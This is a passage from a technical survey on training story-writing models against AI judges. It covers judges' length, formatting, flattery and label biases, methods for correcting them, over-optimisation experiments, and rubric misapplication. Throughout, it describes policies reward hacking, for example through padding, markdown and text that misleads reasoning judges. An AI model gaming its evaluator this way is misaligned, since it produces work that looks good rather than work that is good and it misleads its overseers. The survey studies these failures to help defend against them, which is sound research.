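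The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. In 32.5% of the pairs, the model switched its preference to the other passage. Where both explanations discussed how well the passages followed a formal rule, 30.1% used that point to favor a different passage after the labels changed, compared with 9.0% where both discussed clarity. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge reached its verdict for the stated reason, even when a reader could check that reason.

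These results are compatible with the preference for AI writing that Tutone and colleagues found. A judge could score an AI story highly for its style when the story has no label, and score the same story lower when a label identifies it as AI-written. But without labels, the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages almost exactly half the time, so AI judges don't always prefer AI writing. The task may also matter, because matching a given style is different from writing a good story.

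The simplest precaution in training is to leave all information about the author out of the judge's prompt. A label that applies to every draft may do little harm, since GRPO uses only the differences between the drafts' scores, but a draft can also label itself. If the policy sometimes adds a human author's name under the title and the judge responds as these models did, the name could raise the draft's reward and make later drafts more likely to include one. A program can remove names under the title, but a narrator who mentions having written the story by hand would be harder to catch.

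## Length and formatting: correlations and corrections

Length is the best-documented surface feature that affects judges' scores, partly because a program can count it exactly. A policy can also change it easily. It can write a longer story without improving the plot, by lowering the probability of stopping at each point where the story could end. Raters tend to prefer longer texts. In LitBench's Reddit data, for example, the popular stories were usually the longer ones. This preference is often reasonable, because writers who put in more effort tend to write more, and a longer answer is more likely to cover everything the question asked.

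Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer texts higher regardless of their merits. Even a small bias can matter under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four equally good drafts have 400, 500, 600 and 700 words, and the judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 words. The longest draft gets an advantage of 1.34 and the shortest −1.34. A bias of 0.03 points per 100 words would produce the same advantages.

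### The 2023 findings

Researchers had known for several years that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement the added length explained. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human labels on long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated labels on conversations (RLCD).

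They sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. An increase within a bin can't come from length, so the rest of the gain must come from a shift towards longer outputs. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
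| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 outputs from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length accounted for most of the reward gain on two of the three datasets, and a reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. However, the win rates came from AI judges, which may also have favored longer answers.

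The last row shows that length alone does not explain the length-trained policy's win rate. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight outputs was longer on average than the policy's output but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model led the policy to add description rather than repeat itself. Without that penalty, the policy's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

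The preference data only mildly favored longer texts. Always choosing the longer text would have been right for 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer text.

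These models were small and their outputs averaged fewer than 260 tokens, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current judge scores a thousand-word story.

### How newer judges treat longer texts

Length and score may correlate because longer texts are actually better. Testing whether the score changes when a text is only made longer gives better evidence of bias. This test and the correlation can give very different results for the same judge.

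Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two chatbot answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias had fallen substantially since 2023, but warned against generalizing beyond the single comparison prompt they used. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a regression on the same benchmark, MT-Bench, in which longer answers had an advantage (coefficient 0.163, 95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.268). That analysis included GPT-4, an older judge that Norman and colleagues didn't test, which may explain some of the disagreement.

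Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used an intervention. Five judges compared 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Soumik considered a tie the right verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had tested the same five models:

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for the expanded answer |
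|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge ignores length. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also ramble or contain more mistakes, which could hide a preference for length. Some of the expanded answers may have been slightly better, but that wouldn't explain why the judges differed so much on the same pairs. When Soumik instead cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

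The newest judges seem to penalize obvious padding. Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to add redundant sentences to answers about mathematics and science. When the worse answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 13 percentage points more often than without the padding, while five language models from 2026 chose it 1 to 4 points less often. When the better answer was padded, the 2026 models chose it 10 to 19 points less often. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but padding also makes an answer less clear, so some of this may be good judgement. Clef Flash, a cheaper judge and one of the typed decision models, chose the padded answer 5 to 6 points more often, whether it was the better or the worse one.

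None of these tests used stories. A second sentence about the price of a pen is plainly redundant, but a second paragraph about a storm in a story might be padding or might build tension. Extra scenes and epilogues are also harder to recognize as padding than repeated sentences.

### Correcting a score for length

Suppose draft A of the lighthouse story has 400 words and scores 7.0, while draft B has 700 words and scores 7.6. If the judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 words, B's 300 extra words account for 0.9 points. Subtracting them gives B a corrected score of 6.7, which is lower than A's 7.0.

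The answer depends on how the developer arrived at 0.3. Fitting a line to the lengths and scores of many drafts would give a slope that includes any real improvement that comes with length. If half of the slope reflected fuller scenes and better endings, the bias would be 0.15 points per 100 words, B's corrected score would be 7.15, and B would win. Padding some drafts and scoring them again would better separate the bias from real improvement, but the estimate would apply only to that kind of padding.

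The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts an amount proportional to the output's length from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, the reward failed to increase during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the average output fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but AI judges preferred the penalized policy's outputs to the ordinary policy's only 44% of the time.

ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality. Only the quality head provides the reward during policy training. ODIN separates the heads using correlation, which measures only linear relationships, so the quality score can still depend on length nonlinearly. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used ODIN to pick the best of eight answers, which mainly shifted the choices towards medium lengths.

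Their own method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the bias:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
3. Retrain the reward model to rank the preference pairs correctly while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Alternate between updating the two models every eight steps.

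The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, and sometimes fell slightly. A straight-line penalty would therefore subtract too much from long answers. In the lighthouse example, if the judge's bonus stopped growing at 500 words, only 100 of B's extra words would have raised its score. B's corrected score would be 7.3, and B would win.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of chatbot answers, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reward model:

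| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Average tokens in the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 |

FiMi-RM's overall accuracy barely changed (69.8%, down from 70.1%) because it gained accuracy on one group of pairs and lost it on the other. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy had come from a shortcut, but some of it may have come from pairs in which people preferred the longer answer for its useful detail. They tested the method by using it to select finished answers and relabel preference pairs, not by using its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

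A length correction may not transfer to new kinds of text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a correction raised the correlation between one reward model's scores and length from 0.369 to 0.441 on data unlike the data used to fit the correction. A correction fitted to short chatbot answers could be just as misleading for stories.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, wanted a reward model whose score would stay the same if only the response's length changed. Pairs of responses that differ only in length are hard to obtain, so they enforced a weaker condition. Their method, causal regularization, sorts responses into bins by length and adds a training penalty when the distribution of scores differs between bins. The penalty also detects curved relationships between length and score that a correlation would miss. Policies trained with this reward model had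 higher win rates than policies trained with a length penalty.

Matching the bins is necessary to remove the bias under the method's assumptions, but it isn't sufficient. A reward model could overrate long comedies and underrate long tragedies by the same amount, and the bins would still match. If the longer stories in the data are better, matching also removes a real difference in quality. A second version matches the bins separately for preferred and rejected responses, so longer responses can still score higher overall if people prefer them more often.

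Developers can also balance the training pairs by length, which helped on LitBench. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results:

- On Stack, balancing removed the correlation with length. The policy's outputs shrank to 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so equal numbers of long and short winners did not stop the reward model from relying on length.

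A length-controlled win rate corrects for length in the final evaluation rather than in the reward, by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty raised the ordinary win rate from 61.7% to 62.9% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 58.6% to 57.7%. The controlled rate can also undervalue useful content that makes an answer longer. And because it doesn't affect training, a policy trained on a reward biased toward length will still write too much.

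### When the prompt asks for a long story

Length corrections can do the most damage when length is part of the task. Suppose a prompt asks for a 3,000-word story, and the developer subtracts 0.3 points from the judge's score per 100 words. A draft of the requested length loses 9 points, while one that stops at 1,500 words loses 4.5. The short draft gets the higher reward unless the judge scored the full one at least 4.5 points higher, so training would teach the policy to stop early.

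It makes more sense to measure length against the request. Singhal and colleagues' length-only formula can do this if its target is set to the requested length. For a 3,000-word request, a 2,700-word draft gets 0.9 and a 1,500-word draft gets 0.5. Once most drafts are near the target, they differ little in length, so the judge's length bias has little effect on which one scores higher. The policy could still reach the target by padding, which a word count can't detect, so a judge or reader has to decide whether all of the text belongs in the story.

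Many prompts don't specify a length. The developer could add a length range to each training prompt, which at least makes the intended length explicit, or let the policy determine the length and accept that the judge's preference will influence it.

### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Formatting can affect verdicts even more than length. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. The preference for markdown, measured the same way as the preference for length, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the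 gap is large. For fiction, a program can remove the markdown before the judge reads the draft.

Other features are part of the wording and harder to remove. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed five features of chatbot answers one at a time, using GPT-4o to make an answer longer, turn it into a list, add jargon, flatter the user, or replace a few specific claims with many vague ones. Rewriting can change other things too, so GPT-4o then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature, and the judges compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

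Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. Three prompted judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

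The reward models' training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have preferred it for something that often accompanies jargon, such as expertise, since people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. As with length, the reward models seem to have learned a strong preference from a weak pattern in the data.

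Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding an unwanted feature to answers that people had rejected, then training the models to keep scoring the other answer higher. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had originally chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the training overcorrected. Developers should check how much people like a feature before penalizing it.

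Wang and colleagues tested causal regularization on flattery by making 80% of the preferred answers begin with "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. Causal regularization reduced this to 62.6%, and the version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately reduced it to 19.8%. However, the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would correct a user who was wrong.

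All of these experiments used questions and answers, but the same features can be legitimate in fiction. "She felt the weight of everything she had lost" is vaguer than "She still set two places at the table," but a writer might want it for a narrator who avoids details. Jargon could suit a lighthouse keeper who explains the lamp's machinery to a visitor, and a penalty learned from chatbot answers would make the keeper sound like every other character.

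## Training experiments against AI judges

Tests on fixed texts can't show how well a judge will work as a reward, because a policy in training soon produces drafts unlike any in the test. Researchers therefore train a policy against the judge and periodically have a reference judge score samples of the policy's writing. If the reference judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores keep rising, over-optimisation has begun.

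The training judge usually learns from the reference judge's verdicts, so a gap between the two comes from imperfect imitation rather than different criteria. This design goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

### The over-optimisation curve

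Gao and colleagues tracked the reference judge's score against the policy's distance from its starting point. They measured this with the KL divergence, which averages, over the trained policy's outputs, the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. It is zero if training has changed nothing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the change in the reference judge's score:

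R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises and β how quickly the gains wear off. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 (invented values), the score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5. The gain is gone by d = 12.2, and any further training leaves the policy worse than when it started. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the peak score to 3.1.

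Larger training judges had a lower β and almost the same α, so the scores of policies trained against them peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early, and did not raise the policy's score at a given distance from that model.

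Random error in the judge can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. On average, true quality then rises half as much as the score, so it doesn't decline as the score increases. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to drafts unlike those the judge was trained on, in which a feature that used to accompany quality no longer does.

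The experiments used general instructions and GPT-3-era models, so the fitted values provide little evidence about fiction today. A developer would also need reference scores from a run to estimate its α and β.

### Learning from an expert's comments

In their experiments with 1,000-word stories, Ye and Benton used Qwen3-8B as the policy and a second copy as the training judge. Claude Opus 4.1 was the reference judge, standing in for a human expert.

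Training the policy directly on Opus's scores raised the policy's average score by 39 points out of 100. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than a human expert could supply. The next step was to measure how much of that gain a cheaper training judge could recover.

| Training judge | Share of the gain recovered | Approximate points | Saving in expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
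| Qwen3-8B with Opus's grading prompt | 8% | 3 | Used only to decide when to stop |
| With rubrics based on Opus's comments | Up to 35% | 14 | 50-fold |
| With graded examples for each story prompt | About 35% | 14 | About 30-fold |
| Fine-tuned on fewer of Opus's full gradings | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20-fold |
| Fine-tuned on more of Opus's full gradings | 100% | 39 | 3-fold |

The rubric method works in a cycle:

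1. Opus reads ten stories, its own critiques of them and the weak judge's critiques, then writes a rubric to bring the weak judge closer to its view. It produces 20 versions.
2. A program tests each version on 800 stories that Opus has graded. The three that agree best with Opus become the training judge, and their scores are averaged.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps, and Opus grades 100 of its new stories.
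4. If Opus's average has dropped by more than one standard deviation, the cycle starts again with the policy's current stories. Otherwise training continues.

Most of the expert gradings went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation rather than writing the rubrics. Nearly all the improvement came from the first rewrite. Almost every story soon scored high under the later rubrics, and the policy over-optimised against these rubrics even when their scores still agreed reasonably well with Opus's.

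Showing the judge the same five graded examples for every story helped little, while graded examples specific to each prompt worked about as well as rubrics. In one of those runs, Opus's average score dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and started switching languages. Choosing stories at random for Opus to comment on worked as well as choosing those where the weak judge was least consistent or disagreed most with Opus.

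Fine-tuning the judge on Opus's critiques worked much better, but only with thousands of gradings. With a small number, the judge agreed with Opus less than it had before training. The critiques mattered more than the scores. A judge trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both.

A judge trained only on the scores did badly, even with as much data as the judge that recovered the full gain. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. One plausible reason is that a score of 72 doesn't show whether the dialogue or the ending accounted for it, so the judge can match the scores using any feature that tends to accompany them. But unlike the other judge, the scores-only judge also output a number without writing a critique first, which may explain part of its weakness.

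*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports an advantage for written feedback. Judges picked the best of eight responses to creative-writing prompts through a tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference responses. Responses picked by a judge trained on written feedback had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those picked by a judge trained with Dr. GRPO. However, the experiment did not train a policy on either judge's verdicts, and choosing among eight responses puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than hundreds of training updates do.

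Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random seed. This variation is too small to explain the gap between 8% and 80%, but minor differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Why agreement predicts early gains

Ye and Benton also asked whether a developer could predict a judge's usefulness without running the training. Their argument starts from the fact that the expert's average score can change only if some stories become more probable and others less so. Suppose one small update changes each story's probability in proportion to the advantage the training judge gives it. Then:

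change in expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × training judge's advantage)

Here η is the size of the update. If four lighthouse stories have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the expert would score them 60, 72, 65 and 68, the average product is (−1.41 × 60 + 1.41 × 68) / 4, or 2.8. Because this is positive, the update should raise the expert's average score, even though it doesn't reinforce the expert's favorite story. If the 60 and the 68 were swapped, the same update would lower the average.

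A training judge whose advantages correlate positively with the expert's scores should help at first, even if it is often wrong. The result for the untrained Qwen judge is consistent with this. It correlated weakly with Opus, and the policy trained against it gained a few points before declining.

The prediction covers only one small step from the current policy. Each step changes the stories, and the correlation fell as training went on, fastest for the judges that were easiest to over-optimise against. Re-estimating the correlation during training did not fix the problem. Ye and Benton compared predicted changes in the expert's score with the actual changes, and the predictions were nearly always upward, even while the score was falling. Around step 560 of one run, an estimate based on the actual weight updates did predict a drop, but it was much smaller than the real one.

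They suspect that stories improve gradually, but that incoherence, invented details or runaway length can ruin them within a few updates. An estimate based on small changes will miss such a sudden collapse.

The correlation is still useful for choosing between judges made the same way, such as 20 versions of a rubric. But measuring it reliably takes about 1,000 expert gradings, a large share of the budget when the aim is to save the expert's time.

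### Refreshing the judge

If a judge fails because the stories have changed, it makes sense to train it on the new stories. Developers were already doing this in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes updating the reward models and the policies weekly with fresh human feedback.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If k judges are used in turn, each for an equal part of the distance d, the final score is βd log k higher than with one judge. With the invented values above, a policy that travels a distance of 8 gains 1.3 points with one judge and 5.8 with four. The estimate assumes that each new judge is as good for its part of the distance as the first one was, and that the distances add up.

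Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, refreshed the judge over four rounds of training on general instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safest, since policies that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover.

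Ye and Benton also found this kind of damage hard to reverse. In a further test, they restarted training from the original policy, using judges saved after different rounds. All of these judges agreed with Opus about equally well on the original policy's stories. But training with the first-round judge, which had seen only stories from that policy, did not recover the full gain, while training with the second- and third-round judges did. The later judges had learned something from the optimised stories that made them better rewards, and testing them only on the original policy's stories would not have revealed it.

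### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning before a verdict usually makes a judge agree more closely with a reference judge on fixed texts. Two studies tested whether it also makes the judge a better source of reward, and their results appear to conflict.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general instructions. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the reference judge and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge became badly over-optimised. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, as Gao and colleagues had found, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

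Giving the fine-tuned judge rubrics did not prevent the policies trained with it from declining either. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after, where 100 is perfect agreement.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found text that misled the judges instead of good writing. The reference judge's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, with no later fall. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

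The failure had not shown up in the reference judge's scores or on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 was not used in training and compared responses in pairs, but it comes from the same developer as the reference judge, so it was not a fully independent check.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 models learned its preferences, some reasoning before they gave a verdict and others giving only the verdict. In training by online direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the update made the winner more probable relative to the loser.

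At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed pairs more often than the verdict-only judges did. But training with verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the reference judge. At their best points, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Three of the eight gaps were small enough to be noise in the comparisons, and each setting had only one training run.

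In one run with a reasoning judge, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the fall in the second rating means that the reference judge would pick the step-320 policy's stories over the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

Even among judges of the same type, more accurate ones weren't always better rewards. One reasoning judge trained a better policy from a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy than from a later checkpoint with 82.3%. The policy's size also mattered. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a policy of the same size peaked at about step 320, while one twice as large peaked at about step 130. A more capable policy may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, so a judge that was safe for one policy may need replacing for the next.

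How the reasoning judges were trained may help explain why the two studies' results differ. Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs for correct verdicts, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges that way, the policies trained against them over-optimised much as they did with non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues' apparently successful judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, as had Ye and Benton's best judges. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the judge learns it from the reference judge.

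A less encouraging explanation, that the training and reference judges share mistakes, fits equally well. In all three studies, the most successful training judge worked in the same way as the reference judge. Both wrote out their reasoning in Liu's and Ye's experiments and gave only a verdict in Raychev's. Judges that work alike may make the same mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will score well with both. Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen model compare stories from two of their settings. It chose the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to support either explanation.

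### Collapse into sameness

Even a perfect copy of the expert's judgement would not prevent mode collapse, where the policy's outputs converge on a few patterns. This eventually happened when Ye and Benton trained directly on Opus's scores. They stopped the run by hand based on how far the collapse had gone, so the 39-point figure depends partly on how much repetition they were willing to accept.

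Raychev and colleagues found the same problem in a policy that their reference judge rated highly. At the peak of one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The reference judge was given only two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

Neither reward favored variety. If one opening scores slightly higher than the alternatives on most prompts, the policy can raise its average score by using it everywhere. Someone who asks for ten lighthouse stories will mind the repetition, even if someone who asks for only one may not. A developer can easily catch the problem with a program that counts repeated lines across a few hundred stories.

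### A small experiment with jokes

In an informal 2025 experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO trained Qwen on the scores. When GPT-4.1 was asked only to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes.

A more detailed rubric that rewarded originality stopped the repetition, but the model then wrote absurd jokes, often with an extra joke added at the end, and GPT-4.1 scored these highly. A third prompt asked for a single humor score that took originality into account. The reward again climbed steadily. The best jokes, several of which were about people being cheated by the devil, scored 9 out of 10, but the experimenter found them incoherent and unfunny.

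Changing the judge's instructions helped only sometimes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score for one of these jokes from 6 to 3 when told that it would see both good and bad jokes and should be honest, but someone else who tried a similar approach still got a 7. The experimenter tried many prompts on OpenAI's models, including one stating that non-sequiturs aren't funny, and none reliably brought the scores below 7 or 8.

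The experiment had no reference judge, no comparison group and only a handful of runs, and the judgment that the jokes were bad depends on a few people's sense of humor. But those people noticed the problem immediately, and the reward curve did not show it.

### What a stand-in expert leaves untested

A model in the expert's place makes these experiments affordable. The experts in the Torrance-style study earned $20 for judging each story. At that rate, 150,000 gradings would cost $3 million, and the 3,000 that Ye and Benton's rubric method needed would cost $60,000. (Those experts answered 14 questions about each story, so a simpler grading might cost less.)

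The drawback of this saving is that the experiments can detect a gap between the training judge and the reference judge, but not between the reference judge and people. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their design. Human labels have a similar weakness, since a labeler can choose a text that only appears to be what they wanted.

The limitation affects even Ye and Benton's best result. They treated direct training on Opus's scores as the maximum possible performance, so a policy that over-optimised against Opus would have looked like a success. A judge that "recovers 100%" of the gain is as good as Opus at training a model to raise its Opus scores. No human readers compared the stories from before and after training, so it is unknown how much of the 39 points they would notice.

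A single model is also a simpler target than a group of experts. Its repeated scores for one story vary by a few points, but human experts with different tastes might disagree about which stories are best and comment on different faults. A training judge would have to learn from all of these experts. The 20-fold saving might then shrink, because more gradings would be needed to separate shared standards from personal ones.

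An expert who has read the same opening line forty times will start to mark it down, while Opus grades each story as if it were the first it had read. Human feedback collected during training might therefore reveal a collapse that a model's feedback misses, but only if the same person reads many of the policy's stories.

A developer could run the missing test fairly simply by saving the policy at several points in training, including when the reference judge's scores peak and well after that, and having readers compare the stories without knowing which version produced each one. If readers' preferences peaked much earlier than the reference judge's scores, the policy was over-optimising against both judges.

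## Training experiments against rubrics

A policy can get undeserved rubric credit in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the draft doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that correct verdicts reward a worse draft. The sentence about the lighthouse keeper's lost brother got credit because of an omission in the rubric, so a stronger judge would have credited it too.

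Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately. Their policies answered medical and scientific questions, so any conclusion about literary writing is an extrapolation. Medical rubrics mostly list facts an answer should contain, whereas a story rubric has few facts to list.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO on prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

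On the untrained policy's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes mostly favored the policy. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 4, 3 and 3, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 4, the rate is 40%.

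| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was credit that no panel member would have given. This share can rise when real improvements run out as well as when the judge makes more mistakes. The panel's own score levelled off during these runs, which suggests that real improvements were running out. The share still climbed by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 or 32 billion parameters.

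Results were similar on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

Three errors accounted for nearly all of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Applied to a story rubric, they might look like this:

- Accepting part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The rubric asks that the keeper and her visitor speak in distinct voices and that each hide something from the other. The voices are distinct, nobody hides anything, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
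- Treating something implied as if the text stated it (34.6%). The rubric asks the story to explain why the keeper refuses to leave. The draft says only that she refuses, and the judge infers a reason from an earlier mention of her brother.
- Matching the topic instead of the requirement (29.4%). The rubric asks that the storm force the keeper to choose between the light and her visitor. The draft contains a storm, and the judge accepts it.

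GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. Simplifying the criteria, particularly by splitting compound ones, might therefore help either judge. Grading each criterion in a separate call seems less promising, since it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

Stories rely on readers to infer things, so inferring something the text leaves unstated is not clearly a mistake. A draft that never gives the keeper's reason may be better than one that does. A judge strict enough for medical answers could push a story-writing policy towards spelling everything out.

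Software can also assign a reward unrelated to the draft. *Writer-R1* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models for open-ended writing, gives a draft 0.4 out of 1 if the call to the judge fails or the reply contains no valid scores. This default penalizes a draft regardless of its quality when the other drafts in its group average 0.7, and rewards the policy for writing something the judge can't score when they average 0.3. Leaving unscored drafts out of the group would avoid both problems.

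### Detecting the problem without a second judge

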